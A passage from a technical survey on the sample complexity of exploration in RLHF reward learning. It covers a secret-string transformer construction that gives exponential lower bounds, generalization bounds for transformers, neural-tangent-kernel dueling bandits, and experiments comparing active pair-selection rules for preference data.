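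2. Set the query matrix to zero. All attention scores are then equal, so each of the H + 1 inputs has weight 1/(H+1).
3. Use a single value column. Its entry is H + 1 for each pair (h, s_h), −(H+1)(H−1) for the summary token and 0 elsewhere. The weighted average is then m(a) − (H−1).
4. Apply ReLU and read out the result with weight 1.

Most transformers add a position vector to a token vector instead of giving each position-token pair its own coordinate. In these transformers, a feedforward layer with H ReLU units can first detect the matching pairs, using one unit per position.

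For V = 2 and H = 20, the layer has 41 input coordinates and its value column has length about 410. If we split this factor evenly among the value, output and readout weights, each needs a norm of only about 7.4, so a moderate limit on the weights doesn't exclude the construction.

There are N = V^H secret strings, or 1,048,576 in the example, and a response reveals nothing about s unless it equals s. The learner therefore faces a bandit with N unrelated actions. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the calculations for the threshold neuron give these values:

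- With the zero reward as the reference, the DEC is at least 1 − 1/N − γ/(4N), which stays above 1/2 until γ reaches about 2.1 million.
- The GEC is at least (N−1)/4, or about 262,000.
- Under a uniform prior, the information ratio of posterior sampling is at least 2N(1−1/N)², or about 2.1 million.

Every algorithm has probability at least one half of not finding the secret string within the first N/2 = 524,288 rounds. Each extra binary token doubles all these numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000, ten tokens bring N to about 10⁴⁷. The lower bounds also hold for any class that contains these functions.

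As with the two neurons, the difficulty comes from where the threshold lies. If we lower it from 19 to 15, a random binary string of length 20 gets a positive reward about once in 170 tries. At a threshold of 10, it gets one 41% of the time. Starting from any response with a positive reward, the learner can change one token at a time and see whether the reward rises or falls. It can work out the whole string from twenty such tests, each repeated often enough to average out the noise.

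If the summary token's entry in the value column is instead set to 0 and the output is divided by H, the reward becomes m(a)/H. Because m(a) is never negative, ReLU has no effect, and the reward is linear in V·H indicator features, one for each pair of position and token. The example has 40 of these features, but only 21 are linearly independent, since the two indicators at each position add up to 1. The DEC is of order 21/γ and the GEC of order 21·log T. With the same noise, the information ratio is at most 53, compared with 2.1 million for the secret string. Apart from scale, the two reward functions differ in a single weight, so no measure that depends only on the architecture's size can distinguish the easy class from the hard one.

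### Estimation complexity of transformers

The N secret-string rewards have an estimation complexity of only log N, or about 14. For general attention layers, Edelman and colleagues bound the covering number by limiting the size of the weights instead of counting them.

Their proof first shows how the output of an attention head changes with its weights. Softmax turns a change in the attention scores into a change in the output that is at most a constant times the largest change in any single score. The changes do not add up over the tokens. It is therefore enough to cover the score function and the value function separately, at every token of every training sequence. With n sequences of L tokens, that means covering two simple functions at n·L points. For linear functions with weights of norm B_W and inputs of norm B_X, the logarithm of the covering number is at most of order

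(B_X·B_W/ε)² · log( B_X·B_W·nL/ε ),

so the context length L enters only through a logarithm.

Such a bound can still be much larger than a parameter count. For the value column of the secret-string layer, with norm 410 and ε = 0.1, the squared factor alone is about 17 million, while covering the column's 41 weights directly gives about 310. Norm-based bounds are more useful for networks with very many small weights.

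Later papers tightened these results. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) removes the logarithm of the context length from the bound. *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers* (Truong, 2024) does the same for single-layer transformers and also accounts for low-rank weight matrices. Both give error bounds that fall like 1/√n. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected excess error falls like the log covering number divided by n, for transformers with one or many heads and one or many layers. For a single layer, the constant factor is proportional to the number of heads. If the layers normalize their outputs, the constant depends on the readout weights and the target but not on the depth, which affects the bound only through the covering number.

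All these results assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose one binary string of length 20 has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. A learner that trains on uniformly random strings and predicts 0 for every response has a mean squared error of about one millionth, so by the standard of these papers it has learned the reward almost perfectly. But training a policy on this prediction does not steer it toward the one good response, because every response gets the same predicted reward.

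### A linear head on frozen features

The simplest way to exclude the secret string is to fix the network and learn only its last layer, θ. The reward is then ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩, where φ(x,a) is the d-dimensional vector that the frozen transformer computes for prompt x and response a. The bounds for linear rewards apply whatever network produced the features, so the DEC is of order d/γ, the GEC is of order d up to logarithms, and the information ratio is at most of order d.

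Comparisons add little to this in a linear class, where *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that the reward's unknown overall level acts like one more feature. For a general class with eluder dimension E and rewards in [0,1], its bound rises to order E^1.5/ε, so the unknown level could make learning considerably harder outside the linear case.

With d frozen features, the eluder dimension is of order d only if preferences come from a reward that is linear in those features. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* lets preferences depend on products of the two responses' features, through a low-rank d × d matrix. The eluder dimension is then of order d², and the sequential extrapolation coefficient has a lower bound of the same order. Both are large because the class contains matrices that each act on a single pair of coordinates,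 and the learner may have to test every pair. The logarithm of the covering number is only of order d times the rank.

The practical value of the linear bound depends on the number of candidate responses. Language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters often have d = 4,096. Ignoring constants, if the learner can choose any feature vector, regret of order d√T becomes informative after about 17 million rounds. With 16 candidates per prompt, the bound √(dT·log 16) becomes informative after about 11,000 rounds, which is well within the number of comparisons that developers collect.

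The linear model must also be very accurate, as the secret-string rewards show. Making all N of these rewards exactly linear in the same features requires at least N features, but approximating them requires far fewer. Suppose the strings are binary and have length 40, so that N is about 10¹², and each string is assigned a vector of 4,096 random signs, each divided by 64. By the same kind of counting as in the sphere packing, some assignment makes the inner product of any two different strings' vectors at most 0.17 in absolute value. A linear head whose weights are the vector of s then approximates f_s to within 0.17 at every response. If the rewards were exactly linear in these features, the bound would guarantee useful learning after about 17 million rounds, but finding the string still takes more than 5 × 10¹¹ rounds with probability at least one half.

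Recent theory still assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) study which parts of a fixed dataset to label with rewards. Their theorem, which assumes that the environment's transitions are also linear in fixed features, splits the final policy's shortfall into a term from the dataset and a term from uncertainty about the reward in situations the best policy would reach.

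### Training close to initialization

A second line of theory considers networks in which every layer is trained, but assumes that the weights barely move. The network's output is then nearly linear in the change of its weights, with its gradient at initialization as the feature vector. This vector has one coordinate per parameter. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) notes that a regret bound in terms of the parameter count would be vacuous, and uses an effective dimension instead.

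Suppose there are K candidate responses in each of T rounds. Let G be the matrix of inner products between the gradients at all TK responses, divided by the network's width. This is the neural tangent kernel matrix. Up to logarithmic factors, the effective dimension is

d̃ = log det( I + G/λ ),

where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving the weights. Each eigenvalue μ of G contributes log(1 + μ/λ), so directions with eigenvalues far below λ hardly count. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) notes that the effective dimension is the same, up to logarithms, as the kernel's maximal information gain.

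*Neural Dueling Bandits* extends this approach to comparisons. Its algorithm picks the first response greedily and the second by adding a bonus for differing from the first in ways the data do not yet cover. The paper builds its kernel matrix from differences between gradients, and for rewards in a fixed range the regret is at most of order

( √d̃ + B·√λ ) · √( d̃·T ),

where B bounds the size of the true reward function as measured by the kernel. The guarantee rests on three main assumptions.

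The first is an extremely wide network. The proof has an approximation error that scales as T^(4/3) divided by the sixth root of the width. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing this error to 1/T requires a width of at least order T¹⁴, or about 10⁶⁰ for 20,000 comparisons. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and no real network comes close to satisfying it.

The second assumption is that the smallest eigenvalue of G is some λ₀ > 0, and the third is that d̃ grows more slowly than √T. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, show that these two conflict if λ₀ stays constant. G has TK eigenvalues, each at least λ₀, so

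d̃ ≥ TK · log( 1 + λ₀/λ ).

With T = 20,000, K = 2, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, this is about 3,800, while √T is 141. Bounds of order d̃√T then exceed T, so the published guarantees for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS are vacuous, though the algorithms may still perform well. The guarantees are useful only if λ₀ shrinks as the data grow and most of the kernel's eigenvalues are small.

In the secret-string problem, small kernel eigenvalues reduce the effective dimension but increase B for some secret string, so they do not make the search easier. Let the N strings be the candidate responses, and let μ be the median eigenvalue of their kernel matrix. At least half the eigenvalues are μ or more, so d̃ is at least (N/2)·log(1 + μ/λ). At least half are μ or less, so by the definition of B, B² is at least 1/μ for some secret string. If μ ≤ λ, the product λB²d̃ is therefore at least N/3. If μ > λ, d̃ alone exceeds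 N/3. In both cases the regret bound is at least of order √(NT/3), which is above T until about N/3 rounds.

Later papers improve other parts of the bound. Bae and Lee (2025), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, consider direct feedback of 0 or 1, where earlier bounds contained a factor κ, the inverse of the logistic curve's smallest slope. Their first algorithm replaces κ with √κ, and their second removes κ from the leading term. For feedback from comparisons, *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) proves bounds that adapt to the noise. Both papers still require a sufficiently wide network.

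Deb and colleagues combine a wide network with inverse gap weighting and prove a regret bound that does not involve the effective dimension. The bound is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, where K is the number of candidates, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts. The proof adds small random perturbations to the network's predictions, which give the training loss a unique minimum and keep the regression error of order log T. The result still requires a positive λ₀ and a very wide network. K replaces the effective dimension as the measure of exploration, and it equals N for the secret string.

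### Experiments on exploration

Reward models in practice satisfy neither set of assumptions. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) starts from a 9-billion-parameter language model, replaces its output layer with a reward head, and updates the head and all the layers below it, so the features change during training. The model's width is also far below what the kernel theory requires.

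An experiment at Google DeepMind uses 200,000 training prompts and simulated raters. The simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, draws each choice from the Bradley–Terry model. It is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model being trained, so the true reward probably lies outside the learner's class.

To estimate uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attach an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. Each member is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. The members learn from the same comparisons as the main reward head, but their updates don't change the shared layers. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses. The algorithm then picks the pair whose preference probability varies most across the ensemble and sends it to the simulator for comparison.

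In one example, the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral." The ensemble can thus treat paraphrases as nearly the same response, whereas coverability does not.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method reaches the same win rate against the initial model as offline RLHF with 200,000. Offline RLHF here takes all its responses from the initial model, so the tenfold reduction combines the gain from updating the policy during data collection with the gain from choosing informative pairs. An online version that compares random pairs from the same 16 responses helps to separate the two gains. It does better than offline RLHF but worse than the version with the ensemble. The often-quoted 1,000-fold reduction comes from extrapolating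 a fitted curve to a million comparisons.

Part of the online gain comes from more stable training rather than exploration. Earlier online methods collapsed after some training, and Asghari and colleagues prevent this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Their penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own past weights instead of a fixed reference policy, so the bound e^(R/β) on coverage does not apply.

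*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes uncertainty estimates of this kind as generally too computationally demanding for large language models. In the Gemma experiment, however, the ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters. The overhead is low because the shared layers stay fixed while the ensemble is trained, so the ensemble does not directly represent uncertainty about those layers. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

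#### When exploration does worse than chance

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) find that some standard exploration rules do worse than picking pairs of responses at random. For each prompt, they collect responses from 30 open-weight models and estimate rewards with an ensemble of small networks on a frozen transformer. A selection rule picks two responses, and a large language model judges which is better. They then train an 8-billion-parameter model on these comparisons with DPO and measure its average score on four benchmarks. Separately, they train a new reward model on the same data and test it on RewardBench 2.

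| How the rule picks a pair | Change in average benchmark score | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best responses under two posterior samples (double Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best under one sample, worst under another (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest optimistic gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

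Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. By this standard, double Thompson sampling is significantly worse than random selection on both tests. It finds good responses, as the theory requires, but then compares two good responses with each other, and DPO learns little from such pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB instead pair a good response with a much worse one. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

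The result depends on the training method. Random selection and double Thompson sampling both work much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only with large datasets.

InfoMax resembles the rule that worked well for Asghari and colleagues, but the two studies use the chosen pairs differently. In the Gemma experiment, the pairs train a reward model, which then scores new responses from the current policy. Melikidze and colleagues train the policy directly on the pairs, whose responses come from other models. On RewardBench 2, where the pairs do train a reward model, InfoMax scores 0.019 higher than random selection, just short of their threshold.

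#### Evidence about the worst case

The DEC, the GEC and the largest information ratio over all priors describe the hardest reward in a class, but each experiment tests only one or a few rewards. A good result shows that exploration was manageable for the rewards and candidate responses tested. It can't show that any of these measures is small for transformers, because the secret-string example shows that they are all exponential when the learner may try every response.

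These experiments also would not show whether they had missed a rare good response. With 16 responses to each of 200,000 prompts, the Gemma experiment draws at most 3.2 million responses for comparison. Suppose the highest rewards went to a kind of response that the policy produces with probability one in a billion, and that similar responses earned no extra reward. The chance of seeing even one would be about 0.3%. The reported win rate would almost certainly be the same, since it compares the trained model with the initial model, not with the best possible response.

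A poor result is equally hard to interpret. Double Thompson sampling falls behind random selection because of how DPO uses the data, and the earlier online methods collapsed because of their update rule. Neither study tests how the exploration needed grows with response length. Such a test would need rewards whose best responses are known and rare, and could then count how many comparisons the model needs to find those responses as length increases.
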